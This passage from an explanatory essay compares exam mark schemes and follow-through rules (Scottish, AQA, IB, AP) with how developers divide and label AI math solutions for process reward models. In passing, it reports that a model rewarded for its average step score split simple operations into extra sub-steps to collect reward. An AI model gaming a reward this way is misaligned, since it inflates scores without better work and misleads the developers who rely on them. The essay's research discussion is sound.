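The new layout helped on one question. On the 40-mark writing task, the share of variation in marks due to the students' answers rather than the examiner rose from 48% to 59%. On the 14-mark reading question it hardly changed (60% and 58%). Examiners' marks were no closer together across the two questions combined, with the average examiner 3.7 marks from the median mark under the original layout and 3.8 under the new one. But they used a wider range of marks with the new layout, so a disagreement of the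 same size is less likely to change a student's grade.

Child and colleagues were uncertain whether the new layout had improved reliability. They had also changed several things at once, so they could not tell from the marks which change mattered. Examiners did praise the bold terms and the nearby notes. Seven of the 17 examiners, across both groups, said the scheme for the writing task had too much detail.

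There is little other evidence on mark schemes. AlphaPlus found 115 potentially relevant articles on standardisation, mark schemes and online training, and analysed 76 of them closely, but few offered clear conclusions about schemes. The most consistent theme was that schemes should be clear and no more complicated than necessary. Pinot de Moira used data on more than 27,000 items to examine nine features of levels-based schemes, such as the number of levels and whether the lowest level came first. None of the features had a statistically significant effect on marking accuracy.

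AlphaPlus also describes an experiment by Rezaei and Lovorn in which a scheme failed to direct markers' attention. Participants marked two essays, one well written but off topic and the other relevant but full of spelling and grammar mistakes. The scheme emphasised relevance, but education students preferred the well-written essay with or without it. Nobody had trained them to use the scheme, which may be why it had so little influence.

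### Agreement and fairness

The most direct way to raise agreement between markers is to accept fewer answers. Tisi and colleagues found some consensus that tighter schemes make marking more reliable, but Bramley warns that they can easily change what a question measures. Suppose a question asks for two types of rock, and the scheme accepts igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic. Asking for two types other than igneous would shorten the list and probably raise agreement, but a student who knows only igneous and one other type would lose a mark.

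The logarithm equation from the Scottish paper could have the same problem. Its third mark is for turning x(x + 2) = 8 into a standard quadratic. If the scheme accepted only the line x² + 2x − 8 = 0, markers would rarely disagree. But a student could use a sound method that never produces that line, by adding 1 to both sides of x² + 2x = 8, writing (x + 1)² = 9 and taking square roots.

Agreement can also rise because markers have stopped distinguishing between answers. AlphaPlus describes an International Baccalaureate trial in which 16 markers graded 40 essays, using both separate criteria and a new scheme based on a single overall judgement. With the new scheme, markers matched the senior examiners' grade more than half the time, up from about a third. But the senior examiners gave 80% of the essays a C or a D under the new scheme, compared with 55% under the old one, which made their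 grades easier to match. A process reward that bunched scores in this way would give training methods such as GRPO little to learn from.

Qualifications Scotland describes each mark twice, to keep a scheme easy to apply without excluding unexpected methods. The generic scheme gives the reason for the mark, and the illustrative scheme shows the usual working. For the first mark on the logarithm question, the reason is that the student has combined the logarithms, and the usual working is log₂(x(x + 2)) = 3. Markers normally use the illustrative scheme and turn to the generic one when a student uses a method that the illustrative scheme doesn't show.

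Suppose a student writes the 3 as log₂ 8 and moves it to the left-hand side:

$$\log_2\frac{x(x+2)}{8} = 0, \qquad \frac{x(x+2)}{8} = 2^0$$

The student has combined the logarithms and then written the equation in exponential form. The first two marks are for these steps, so a marker can give both, even though neither line matches the usual working.

This works only if the stated reason is general enough. A marker who reads "put it in standard quadratic form" literally would still deny the mark to a student who wrote (x + 1)² = 9, but could award it if the reason were "reach a quadratic that is ready to solve".

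Pollitt and colleagues, whose work AlphaPlus summarises, rank mark schemes by how much they help markers with answers nobody predicted. The least helpful contain something like "1 mark for suitable answer". Schemes with a model answer rank next, and schemes that list acceptable and perhaps unacceptable answers rank above those. The most helpful also include the principle behind the decisions. The ranking is based mainly on argument and on a survey of GCSE papers, but the finding that markers are less accurate on unusual answers supports it.

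Markers can still overlook a principle when it sits among other guidance. AlphaPlus cites a report on national English tests for 14-year-olds. The mark schemes gave markers assessment objectives, sample content, performance criteria and example answers, but the markers relied mainly on the performance criteria and remained unclear about several key issues.

### Mark schemes written by AI models

A developer who wants mark schemes for thousands of training problems will probably have a model write them. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) did this for ProofBench, a set of 145 competition problems with AI-written proofs that experts marked out of seven. The model received each problem with its reference solution and listed checkpoints worth marks, things that earn nothing, and deductions.

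Two experts rated draft schemes from 0 (completely incorrect) to 3 (as good as an expert's) to choose the model and the prompt. On 18 problems, they preferred Gemini-2.5-Pro to OpenAI's o3. On a further 36, they slightly preferred schemes written without worked examples in the prompt. Both experts gave 35 of 36 schemes a 2 or a 3. They later judged about 85% of the schemes in the final dataset to be reasonable and high-quality, leaving roughly 20 problems with weaker schemes.

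The experts' comments on the drafts are more useful to a scheme writer than their ratings. The experts thought the most significant fault was that many schemes gave partial credit for stating a lemma (an intermediate result), a definition or a formula without a proof or any sign of why it mattered. OCR's rule about quoted formulas guards against the same fault.

The experts also found that the model's schemes usually gave partial credit for steps in the official solution. One problem, from the 2024 United States Emergent Mathematicians Olympiad, required students to prove a bound, a limit on how large or small a quantity can be. The competition's own scheme based partial credit on the strength of the bound a student proved. The model's scheme based it on steps in the official solution, so a student who proved a useful but weaker bound in another way could get nothing. Ma and colleagues attribute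 this to the model's inability to anticipate other approaches without examples.

A less serious complaint was that several schemes deducted marks for small calculation errors, although the prompt had told the model not to.

The published prompt addresses some of these faults. It requires a separate list of checkpoints for each legitimate approach, and only the list with the highest total counts. It also requires a list of things that earn no marks. The resulting scheme for a 2025 problem about polynomials gives two marks for proving a lemma by either of two standard theorems, one for a partial proof, and none for merely stating theorems. The experts who marked the proofs treated the schemes as guidance and could credit valid methods that were not in them.

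Even with a good prompt, a model can write two mark schemes that differ enough to change the marks. Ma and colleagues had the same model write a second set of schemes from the same prompt. An AI marker came within one mark of the experts on 76.5% of proofs with the original schemes and 70.0% with the new ones. The original schemes had an advantage because the experts had used them too.

### A scheme repaired for two routes

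A small example shows how to correct both of the main faults. The problem is to prove that n³ − n is a multiple of 6 for every positive whole number n. Suppose the official solution factorises the expression into (n − 1)n(n + 1), and a model drafts this four-mark scheme:

1. Factorises n³ − n as (n − 1)n(n + 1): 1 mark.
2. Notes that these are three consecutive whole numbers: 1 mark.
3. States that the product of three consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 6: 1 mark.
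4. Concludes that n³ − n is a multiple of 6: 1 mark.

A student can get full marks here without proving anything important, because the statement in line 3 is exactly what remains to be proved after the factorisation. But a student who gives a complete proof by induction gets at most the mark for the conclusion.

The repaired scheme borrows the Scottish division between the reason for a mark and its usual appearance, and gives marks for what the student has proved:

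| Reason for the mark | Usual working: factorising | Usual working: induction |
|---|---|---|
| Starts a valid argument that covers every n | n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1) | The value is 0 when n = 1, and going from n to n + 1 adds 3n(n + 1) |
| Proves that n³ − n is even | Of two consecutive whole numbers, one is even | It starts at 0, and n(n + 1) is always even, so each increase is even |
| Proves that n³ − n is a multiple of 3 | Of three consecutive whole numbers, one is a multiple of 3 | It starts at 0, and each increase is a multiple of 3 |
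| Explains why it is therefore a multiple of 6 | 2 and 3 have no common factor | It starts at 0, and each increase is a multiple of 6 |

Three things earn nothing: testing particular values of n, naming induction without using it, and stating the fact about three consecutive numbers without proof.

A student who proves only that n³ − n is even now gets two marks by any route, including the short argument that n³ and n are either both even or both odd. A third route, checking each possible remainder when n is divided by 6, isn't in either column of usual working, but a marker can use the reasons to credit it.

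Each row can earn its mark only once, so a student can't collect two opening marks by starting both routes. The ProofBench prompt prevents this by allowing marks from only one route. Here that rule would be too strict, because a student could factorise to prove evenness and use induction to prove divisibility by 3, which together make a complete proof.

The repaired scheme takes longer to read, and applying its reasons takes more judgement than matching a line of algebra. Markers are most likely to disagree on "Starts a valid argument that covers every n", since they may have different views of how much of a start is enough. Exam boards try their schemes on real scripts before finalising them. A developer could do the same with a few dozen AI solutions, having two people mark them independently and rewriting any row on which they differ. Because training changes the solutions a model writes,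 the developer would need to repeat this check as new methods appear.

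## Choosing how finely to divide a solution

A marker using the repaired scheme for n³ − n makes four decisions, however long the proof is. A PRM usually has no fixed list of decisions, so whoever divides the solution into steps also sets the number of judgements. With many small steps, a label can identify the line that went wrong, but the marker has more chances to mislabel something. A few large steps need fewer labels, but marking a long step "wrong" doesn't show where the mistake is. The coarsest division is an outcome reward, which *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) treats as a process reward with a single step.

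### How small disagreements add up

The simplest model assumes that two markers agree on every decision with the same probability, p, and that agreeing on one makes them neither more nor less likely to agree on the next. They then agree on two decisions with probability p × p, and on n decisions with probability

$$P(\text{agree on all } n) = p^n$$

Bramley tested this on the 2006 exam marks, using the one-mark items to set p and then predicting exact agreement on larger items:

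| Marks for the item | Objective: observed | Objective: predicted | Points-based: observed | Points-based: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.994 | (sets p) | 0.967 | (sets p) |
| 2 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| 3 | 0.969 | 0.982 | 0.920 | 0.903 |
| 4 | 0.970 | 0.976 | 0.897 | 0.873 |
| 5 | – | – | 0.857 | 0.843 |
| 6 | – | – | 0.850 | 0.815 |

The formula predicts agreement well, considering that it contains only one number. There were only 17 six-mark points-based items and 18 four-mark objective ones, so the gap between predicted and actual agreement in any one group is weak evidence. Still, agreement on points-based items was higher than predicted regardless of how many marks they were worth. Bramley suggests that markers make mistakes less often when consecutive decisions concern the same answer than when they move to a new one.

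A small part of the gap comes from how Bramley measured agreement. Bramley compared total marks for the item, so two markers who each withheld a different mark counted as agreeing. If disagreements are equally likely in either direction, this accounts for less than one percentage point of the 3.5-point gap at six marks.

Marking an AI solution often takes many more decisions than marking an exam question. At the points-based rate of 0.967, two markers would agree on every label in a 20-step solution about 51% of the time. At the objective rate of 0.994, they would do so about 89% of the time. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that most open models that reason at length produce more than 150 steps when a program splits their output at blank lines. Over 150 steps, the markers would agree on every label less than 1% of the time at the points-based rate and about 41% of the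 time at the objective rate.

These figures are rough guides at best, because agreement on one step is doubtfully independent of agreement on the others in AI solutions. Some solutions are much easier to mark than others. Suppose markers always agree on half the solutions and agree on each step of the other half with probability 0.934. Average agreement per step is still 0.967, but the markers now agree on all 20 steps in 63% of solutions instead of 51%. Labels for prefix correctness are also linked by definition. If one marker puts the first error at step 5 and another puts it at step 12, that single disagreement makes seven of their labels differ.

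The value of p also changes when the steps get bigger. If someone merges two steps and the marker still has to check both, the chance of agreeing on everything in them is p², as before. Agreement on the label may rise, because two markers who find different mistakes in the merged step both call it wrong, but this only hides their disagreement. Merging does help when the original steps were hard to judge separately, such as half a sentence and the equation that completes it.

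How much a stray label matters depends on how the developer uses it. If a PRM learns from each label separately, about 3.3% of its labels are disputed at the points-based rate, whether solutions have five steps or 50. If the developer uses first-error labelling, or scores a solution by its lowest step score, one false alarm can change the result for the whole solution.

### Exam papers with short and long questions

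Differences in marking affect totals less. Dhawan and Bramley (2013), in *Estimation of inter-rater reliability*, used marks from seeds to compare four pairs of papers that the exam board OCR set in June 2011. The two papers in each pair had the same total, either 60 or 90 marks. The "short" paper had 30 to 43 items, each worth less than eight marks, and the "long" paper had 12 to 19 items, at least one of them worth eight marks or more.

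On the short papers, between 60% and 96% of the markers' totals were within one mark of the definitive total, compared with 23% to 37% on the long papers. The short papers required far more decisions, but a disagreement on a one-mark item changes the total by only one mark, and another disagreement may cancel it. A marker can be several marks out on a single essay. This is a reason for developers to add or average step scores rather than take the minimum when there are many steps and the labels are imperfect.

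The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of item size, because the long papers also included essay questions with levels-based schemes. Markers were about equally accurate on one-mark items in both kinds of paper, which suggests that the longer items, not the markers, caused the difference. Dhawan and Bramley also report average exact agreement on single items of 78% for short papers and 33% for long ones. Those percentages are hard to reconcile with the totals. On one short paper, 86% agreement over 34 items would mean nearly five disagreements per script, yet 96% of totals were within a mark.

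Massey and Raikes's *Item-Level Examiner Agreement* found no simple relationship between how many marks an item carried and how well examiners agreed. Examiners re-marked clean copies of about 300 scripts in each of five subjects, and agreement was measured as the share of variation in marks due to the students' answers. In chemistry, this share rose from 0.84 on one-mark points-based items to 0.89 on three-mark items. In economics, it fell from 0.77 on two-mark items to 0.52 on three-mark items. These results don't contradict Bramley, who measured exact agreement. If nearly every student earns the mark on a one-mark item, there is little variation to explain, and a few disagreements can produce a low figure. But the results do suggest that agreement depends on the subject and the kind of answer as well as the number of marks.

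### A mark covers a decision, not a line

Exam boards don't have to decide where one step ends and the next begins, because they award marks for decisions the student has made. Bramley quotes a question about the total energy, in kilowatt-hours, that three lamps transform in 12 hours. The mark scheme gives one mark for 0.018 × 12 × 3 and one for the result, 0.65. A student who writes "0.018 × 12 × 3 = 0.65" earns both marks with one line. Another might take three lines to earn the first mark, by working out the energy for one lamp, noting that there are three lamps, and then writing the multiplication by 3.

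Layout therefore does not affect the number of judgements, but the scheme's writer still chooses how much each one covers. In the Scottish logarithm question, one mark covers both solving the quadratic and rejecting −4. AQA's similar question gives a separate mark for each.

An AI solution to a short problem illustrates the options. A rectangle is 3 cm longer than it is wide, its perimeter is 26 cm, and the task is to find its area. The correct answer is 40 cm². A model writes the following, with a blank line after each numbered piece:

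1. Let the width be w. The length is w + 3, so:
2. 2(w + w + 3) = 26
3. Expanding the brackets and solving:
4. 4w + 3 = 26, so w = 5.75
5. The area is 5.75 × 8.75 ≈ 50.3.

The model forgot to double the 3 when it expanded the brackets. If the labels are for local validity, a marker can record this much under each of three divisions:

| Division | Steps | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| At blank lines | The five numbered pieces | Right, right, nothing to judge, wrong, right |
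| By decision | Set up the equation; expand the brackets; solve for w; find the area | Right, wrong, right, right |
| None | The whole solution | Wrong |

Dividing at blank lines puts the mistake in piece 4, but that piece also contains a correct solution of 4w + 3 = 26, which gets no credit. Piece 3 only announces what the model is about to do, so it makes no claim that could be false. A marker with only two labels would probably call it right, and the model would earn a reward for it. If the solution isn't divided at all, it gets the same label as it would if the model had confused perimeter with area. Only dividing by decision identifies the expansion as the mistake, and that requires splitting piece 4 in two, which a rule based on line breaks can't do.

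### How AI researchers divide solutions

Most researchers divide solutions into steps at line breaks. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) calls splitting at blank lines a practical and commonly accepted default. It traces the practice to PRM800K but acknowledges that researchers have done little to validate it. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) also uses line breaks, and treats each non-empty line of a computer program as a step. A response with no line breaks counts as one step, however long it is.

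The default is better than the rectangle example might suggest. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) sorted the paragraphs of long AI solutions by the kind of mental process they contained, such as organising information. About 82% contained exactly one kind. In a sample of 100 solutions, splitting at sentences rather than paragraphs raised the share with one kind from 73% to 89%, but also raised the average number of pieces to label from 112 to 182. But a paragraph with one kind of process can still contain several decisions, so these percentages don't show that paragraphs are the right size for marking.

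A problem specific to AI is that the model being trained controls the layout of its solutions. *ExpRL* (2026) divided solutions at a heading marker that its starting model already used. After training, many solutions had only one such section or none, leaving few steps to reward separately. *ExpRL* attributes this mainly to the way its training clipped the length of responses, because a related model trained without clipping kept a much wider range of section counts. Training can also increase the number of steps. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a model rewarded partly for its average step score split simple operations into extra sub-steps.

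Some researchers look for signal words as well as blank lines. *ATTNPO* (2026) starts a new step at words such as "First" if they follow a blank line. It also starts one at every "Wait", because that word often introduces a redundant check that the method aims to penalise. It joins a piece that begins with "Therefore" to the piece before it. These rules would have little effect on the rectangle solution, which uses none of these words.

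#### Regrouping by meaning

A language model can instead group lines that belong together. Xiong and colleagues noticed that small models tend to put blank lines around equations, so splitting at blank lines makes "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" one step and the equation after it another. They wrote rules for better steps, which they call chunks. Each chunk must have one purpose and an unbroken line of reasoning. A new chunk starts when the solution enters a new phase, such as checking the answer.

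A large model applied these rules to correct solutions from a smaller one, and the researchers kept only the divisions that reproduced the original text exactly. They then trained the smaller model on these divided solutions so that it would mark its own chunks as it wrote. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the average number of steps fell from 9.6 to 6.0, while accuracy on competition problems hardly changed, going from 44.2% to 44.7%. These chunks can be larger than an exam decision. For example, expanding the brackets and solving for w would probably go into one chunk, as a single self-contained calculation.

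Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, worked with longer solutions, in which models often revisit their own work. They replaced every line break with a space, so that the old layout could not influence the new division, and had a language model divide the text into new steps. Solutions by the model they trained on this data averaged 7 steps on primary-school problems and 26 on a set of hard competition problems. The competition solutions averaged about 12,900 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), or roughly 500 per step. Xiong and colleagues found only about 30 tokens per step in long reasoning split at blank lines. Steps of 500 tokens need fewer labels per solution, but a reader could have to search most of a page for the mistake.

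*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) merges steps after labelling them. In solutions with a correct answer, consecutive steps with the same label become one "thought", which earns a single reward. A model therefore can't increase its reward by extending a run of correct steps. This resembles a mark scheme's cap on repeated correct work, though a run of correct steps may contain several decisions that an examiner would credit separately.

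#### Uncertainty and premises

Splitting a solution where the model is uncertain produces steps that are closer to decisions. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If one token has nearly all the probability, the continuation is close to automatic, but if several are plausible, the model faces something like a choice. Researchers measure this spread as entropy and start new steps where it is high. According to *TRACES* (2026), which surveyed ways of dividing solutions and found no agreed definition of a step, this method often separates equations that belong together. It also requires access to the model's internal probabilities, and it can miss mistakes that the model makes with complete confidence. If entropy were low when the model wrote 4w + 3, no new step would start at the faulty expansion.

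Linking steps to their premises changes what the marker has to look at without changing the steps themselves. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) define a step's premises as a set of earlier steps that is enough to check the step, but would not be if any member were removed. For the area in piece 5, the premises are piece 1, which gives the length as w + 3, and piece 4, which gives w. The marker doesn't need the perimeter equation.

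Mukherjee and colleagues tried two ways of finding the premises with a language model. The model can list them all at once, or consider each earlier step in turn, which would take 190 questions for a 20-step solution. Missing a premise is worse than including an unnecessary one, because the marker may be unable to check the step without it. When an open model with 70 billion parameters listed them all at once for competition problems, it found 97% of the premises, though about 30% of the steps it named weren't premises. The links between steps and their premises also help to separate native errors from inherited ones.

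### Experiments on step size

Few studies change only how solutions are divided. The most informative is by Xiong and colleagues, who trained PRMs on solutions split either at blank lines or into chunks and tested them on ProcessBench, the benchmark for finding the first error. For a PRM that writes out its reasoning before each verdict and is trained with rewards, chunks raised the score from 32.4 to 36.1 under one labelling rule and from 31.0 to 36.2 under another. For a plain classifier, they made almost no difference (27.5 and 27.2 under the first rule, 23.9 and 24.1 under the second). Xiong and colleagues think training with rewards is more sensitive to uninformative steps.

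Using chunks also reduced the number of steps to label from 5.5 million to 3.5 million. At 16 continuations per step, that saves about 32 million continuations.

The experiment changed slightly more than how the solutions were divided, because the chunked solutions came from a model with extra training. Part of the gain may also come from a closer match with the test, because ProcessBench used a language model to regroup its solutions too, and Yang, He and colleagues based their own procedure on it. A PRM trained on half-sentences would be at a disadvantage on that test, even if its judgement were equally good.

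Once a PRM is trained, the division may matter less. Yang, He and colleagues had four PRMs choose among ten solutions to each of 30 competition problems. They split the solutions either at blank lines or at words that signal reflection, and switching between the two changed no PRM's score by more than one problem.

Hu, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Coarse-to-Fine Process Reward Modeling for Mathematical Reasoning*, merged adjacent steps into groups of a fixed size, regardless of their meaning. They gave each merged step the label of its last member and added the merged steps to the original training data. Merging pairs raised best-of-N accuracy by 0.5 to 3.4 points across three training methods, two base models and two sets of problems. With groups of four, one method gained nothing on one set and lost accuracy on the other. Larger groups may hide too many mistakes, particularly under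 this labelling rule, which ignores a mistake in the first step if the last step is right. But the gains from merging could come partly from the added training examples.

A single judgement of the whole solution seems too coarse to replace step labels. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) tested this replacement, keeping the same language model as judge and the same check on the final answer. The resulting model was 2.37 points less accurate on average than one trained with step labels, and used 25% more tokens.

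Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested the division on 21 research-level proofs, 11 valid and 10 flawed. To be right about a flawed proof, the model also had to identify a faulty step. The same model checked the proofs in three ways, with these averages over three runs:

| How the model checked the proof | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs caught (of 10) | Total right |
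|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text at once | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| One sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Step by step, recording what each step depends on | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Checking sentence by sentence helped with both valid and flawed proofs. Recording dependencies caught one more flawed proof but rejected one more valid one, so the marking became stricter without getting more proofs right overall. In this version the model could also split a step again if it contained more than one substantial inference, much as an examiner might ask for an extra line in a mark scheme. The differences amount to a few proofs, and a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged all 21 correctly when asked once to find flaws in the whole text. Sun suspects that it had seen material about these problems in training. If it hadn't, a stronger marker may benefit less from having the proof divided.

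Markers can judge a solution in larger units than those in which the model is rewarded. In *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026), an outcome reward alone gave an accuracy of 48.0%. Adding a PRM's step rewards, with every token in a step receiving the same amount, raised it to 50.6%. Dividing each step's reward unevenly among its tokens instead raised it to 53.8%, with no extra labels. A developer could therefore have markers judge whole decisions and have a program distribute the reward among the tokens. The program would still be estimating which tokens deserved it, since no marker had judged them individually.

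## What examiners award after a mistake

In the rectangle problem, the model expanded the brackets wrongly but did everything after that correctly. An examiner would usually give a student some of the marks for that later work, a practice exam boards call follow-through.

Follow-through is meant to ensure that a student loses marks for a mistake only once. Suppose a question has five stages, each worth one mark, and each stage uses the result of the one before. If every mark required a correct result, a student who made a mistake at the first stage would score 0, while a student who made the same mistake at the last stage would score 4. With follow-through, both score 4. A score of 0 would also be misleading, since the first student carried out four of the five stages properly.

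However, a mistake can make the rest of a question easier or remove what the question was meant to test. Unlimited follow-through would then give students marks for skills they never had to use, so boards restrict it in different ways.

### The Scottish rules

In its 2026 instructions for Higher maths, Qualifications Scotland tells markers to mark everything after an error, even if an early line shows a fundamental misunderstanding. The main condition is that the later work is about as difficult as the working in the illustrative scheme.

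Notes on individual questions apply this condition to particular mistakes. In one question, students have to integrate an expression that includes 7/x². The first mark is for rewriting this term as 7x⁻². A later mark is for integrating it, but only if the student's version still has a negative power. A student who rewrites the term as 7x² therefore loses both marks, even if they integrate 7x² correctly.

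Examiners may withhold a later mark even when a mistake leaves the remaining work about as hard. Another question asks for the gradient of y = 2x + 4√x when x = 9. The correct derivative is 2 + 2x^(−1/2), and two of the sample answers get the second term wrong. One student writes 2x^(3/2), substitutes 9 and gets a gradient of 56. The other writes (8/3)x^(3/2) and gets 74. Both lose the mark for differentiating the term, but only the first earns the mark for evaluating the gradient, although the arithmetic is about equally hard. The first student's term has the right coefficient but the wrong power, which the instructions accept as limited evidence of differentiation. The second student doesn't earn the evaluation mark because they integrated the term.

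Under a separate rule for copying errors, the student loses the next process mark (the mark for the next piece of working). In the example given, a student starts from x² + 5x + 7 = 9x + 4, drops the square while collecting terms, and writes x − 4x + 3 = 0. That loses one mark, and going on to x = 1 loses another, because the student is no longer solving a quadratic. But a student who writes the same faulty line and continues with (x − 3)(x − 1) = 0 was evidently still thinking of x², so the examiner gives them the benefit of the doubt and awards both marks.

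If a student repeats an error within a question, markers penalise it only once. In a question on vectors, for instance, a student who forgets to label two vectors loses a mark for the first omission but not for the second. A student who makes the same error in a different question loses another mark.

Follow-through does not normally cover the last mark of a "show that" question. The question states the result, so writing it down proves little. After an error, a student can usually reach that result only by making a second error or by writing something that doesn't follow from their own working.

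### Candidate A and the logarithm equation

The Scottish logarithm question, log₂ x + log₂(x + 2) = 3 with x positive, shows both follow-through and its limits. Candidate A evaluates 2³ as 6 and writes:

$$\begin{aligned}
\log_2(x(x+2)) &= 3\\
x(x+2) &= 6\\
x^2+2x-6 &= 0\\
x &= -1 \pm \sqrt{7}\\
x &= \sqrt{7}-1
\end{aligned}$$

The first line earns the mark for combining the logarithms. The second line loses the mark for exponential form, because the right-hand side should be 8. Candidate A then earns the other two marks as follow-through, for putting the equation in standard quadratic form, solving it, and rejecting the negative root. First-error labelling would ignore this work, which is, if anything, harder than the expected solution, since x² + 2x − 8 factorises into whole numbers and x² + 2x − 6 doesn't. Candidate A scores three out of four.

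Candidate B writes 3² instead of 2³, solves x² + 2x − 9 = 0 correctly, and also scores three. Confusing the base with the power suggests a weaker grasp of logarithms than an arithmetic slip does, but both mistakes lose the same number of marks.

Now suppose a student evaluates 2³ correctly but expands x(x + 2) as x + 2x. The equation becomes 3x = 8, which the student correctly solves to get x = 8/3. The third mark is for a quadratic, so the student loses it. They also lose the fourth, which a note restricts to solving a polynomial of degree two or higher. The student made no second mistake, but solving 3x = 8 takes one division and gives only one root, so it doesn't show that they can solve a quadratic or decide which root to reject.

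A student who makes both mistakes gets 3x = 6, and so x = 2, which is the right answer to the original question. Here are the marks under the Scottish notes:

| Mistake | Combine logs | Exponential form | Quadratic form | Solve | Total | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2³ = 6 (Candidate A) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | √7 − 1 (wrong) |
| x(x + 2) = x + 2x | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8/3 (wrong) |
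| Both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 (right) |

An outcome reward would rank these solutions in nearly the opposite order, with full reward for the last and none for the other two. The Scottish instructions warn markers that a correct answer doesn't necessarily deserve full marks.

### Which marks survive an error at other boards

Markers in Scotland give follow-through marks unless something rules them out, whereas Cambridge International's markers give them only where the mark scheme allows, according to its *FAQs for IGCSE Mathematics 0580 0980*.

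AQA takes this second approach to accuracy marks. The scheme must label the mark A1ft and state which earlier marks the student needs. For example, on a three-mark question about multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers), a student who starts with a wrong matrix but multiplies it perfectly loses the independent mark for the matrix and keeps the other two. A student who starts with the right matrix but makes errors in the multiplication also scores two, because the follow-through mark is only for students who had the wrong matrix. A student who needs follow-through can't get full marks, except on a later part of a multi-part question.

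Students lose more of the later credit after a mistake when one method mark depends on another. In another AQA example, students find an angle in three steps, each worth a method mark. They calculate 25 × 2 ÷ 4 = 12.5, multiply that by 3/5 to get 7.5, and write tan x = 4/7.5. One student forgets to divide by 4 and multiplies 50 by 3/5, which is the right operation on the wrong number. The second mark depends on the first, so the student gets neither. The third mark doesn't depend on the others, and the student could apparently have earned it by using their own result, 30, in place of 7.5. They use 25 instead and score nothing.

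The International Baccalaureate's *Mathematics analysis and approaches paper 1 TZ1 HL markscheme* (2025) allows full marks for part (b) of a question if a student correctly uses a wrong answer carried over from part (a). Within a part, a student can still earn method marks after an error, but no further accuracy marks for work that relies on the error.

The same paper has a four-mark logarithm equation with two method marks and two accuracy marks. If the Scottish question divided its marks this way, Candidate A would probably score two instead of three. The marker would give both method marks for handling the logarithms, but Candidate A would lose the first accuracy mark because 6 is wrong and the second because the final answer uses the 6. If the paper had instead asked for x(x + 2) in part (a) and for x in part (b), Candidate A could have earned every mark in part (b). The number of marks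 lost for a mistake therefore depends partly on where the question's writer divided it into parts.

Students who fail to prove the result printed in a "show that" question are meant to use it anyway in the next part. If they carry on with their own wrong value, the International Baccalaureate gives them no follow-through marks, because their value contradicts information in the question.

### When an error makes a question easier

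When an error makes a question much simpler, the International Baccalaureate leaves the decision largely to the marker, who should give fewer follow-through marks after considering what each mark is for and how it relates to the simpler version. This resembles the Scottish condition about difficulty, but it relies on markers agreeing about how much an error helped, whereas the Scottish note settles the 3x = 8 example in advance.

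An error can also lead to an impossible value. The International Baccalaureate withholds the mark for a final answer such as sin θ = 1.5, because a sine can't exceed 1. Scotland's marking instructions are more lenient on one trigonometry question, in which a right-angled triangle has a hypotenuse of 13 and a side of 5, so the third side is 12. Some students add the squares instead of subtracting them and get √194, which makes the sine of one angle about 1.07. They lose the mark for that sine, but throughout the question markers ignore that the value is impossible and give follow-through marks for later work.

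College Board's *AP Calculus BC Scoring Guidelines* (2025), for an exam that American students can take for university credit, spell out the consequences of errors question by question. One question gives the gradient of a curve as dy/dx = (3 − x)y² and asks for the second derivative at the point (1, −1). Students have to differentiate the gradient, using both the product rule and the chain rule, and each rule is worth a point. A third point is for the value, −9. The treatment of students who use only one of the rules is uneven:

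- A student who neglects the product rule but applies the chain rule can write −2y(dy/dx). This gives 4, and the student earns the third point because 4 is consistent with the expression.
- A student who applies the product rule but forgets the chain rule can write −y² + 2y(3 − x). This student can't earn the third point, even with correct arithmetic.

The guidelines don't explain the difference, but it may be that the second expression is easier. It contains no dy/dx, so the student doesn't have to work out the gradient and substitute it.

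Elsewhere in the exam, a student who finds the wrong antiderivative (the function that integration produces) also loses the point for the final value of the integral. Students lose fewer points for errors carried over from earlier parts. A student who brings two wrong derivatives into the next part can still earn both points there by using them to write a consistent polynomial approximation. Throughout the exam, College Board also deducts at most one point per nine-point question for poor rounding.

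A simpler way to limit later credit is to cap it. The New York State Education Department (2022), in its scoring policies for a grade 4 maths test, gives no more than half the credit to a student who makes a conceptual error, meaning a mistake in understanding rather than calculation. If the Scottish question had a cap like this, Candidate A would keep three marks, but Candidate B might drop to two for confusing 2³ with 3². Markers would first have to agree that Candidate B misunderstood logarithms and didn't just swap two digits by accident. The Scottish scheme gives Candidate B three marks in either case.

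### Misreading the question

Boards treat misreading separately, perhaps because a student who copies a number wrongly may still do everything else right. The deductions vary widely. Suppose a six-mark question has three method marks and three accuracy marks. A student misreads a number at the start, which leaves the question just as hard, and makes no other mistake. The general rules would give these totals:

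| Board | What the misreading costs | Total out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications Scotland | The next process mark | 5 |
| International Baccalaureate | The first mark, even if it is for method | 5 |
| Pearson | Two of the accuracy or independent marks gained in that part | 4 |
| AQA | All accuracy and independent marks that follow | 3 |

Pearson applies its two-mark deduction only if the misreading does not change the character of the question or materially simplify it. The International Baccalaureate lets markers give fewer marks if the misreading makes the question much simpler.

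The boards also disagree about what counts as misreading. In AQA's question about the angle, one student correctly calculates 12.5 and then copies it as 15.2. They keep all three method marks and lose only the accuracy mark. The International Baccalaureate would treat this as an ordinary error, since its misreading rule covers only values and information from the question. Scotland's rule covers errors in copying from either the question or the student's own working.

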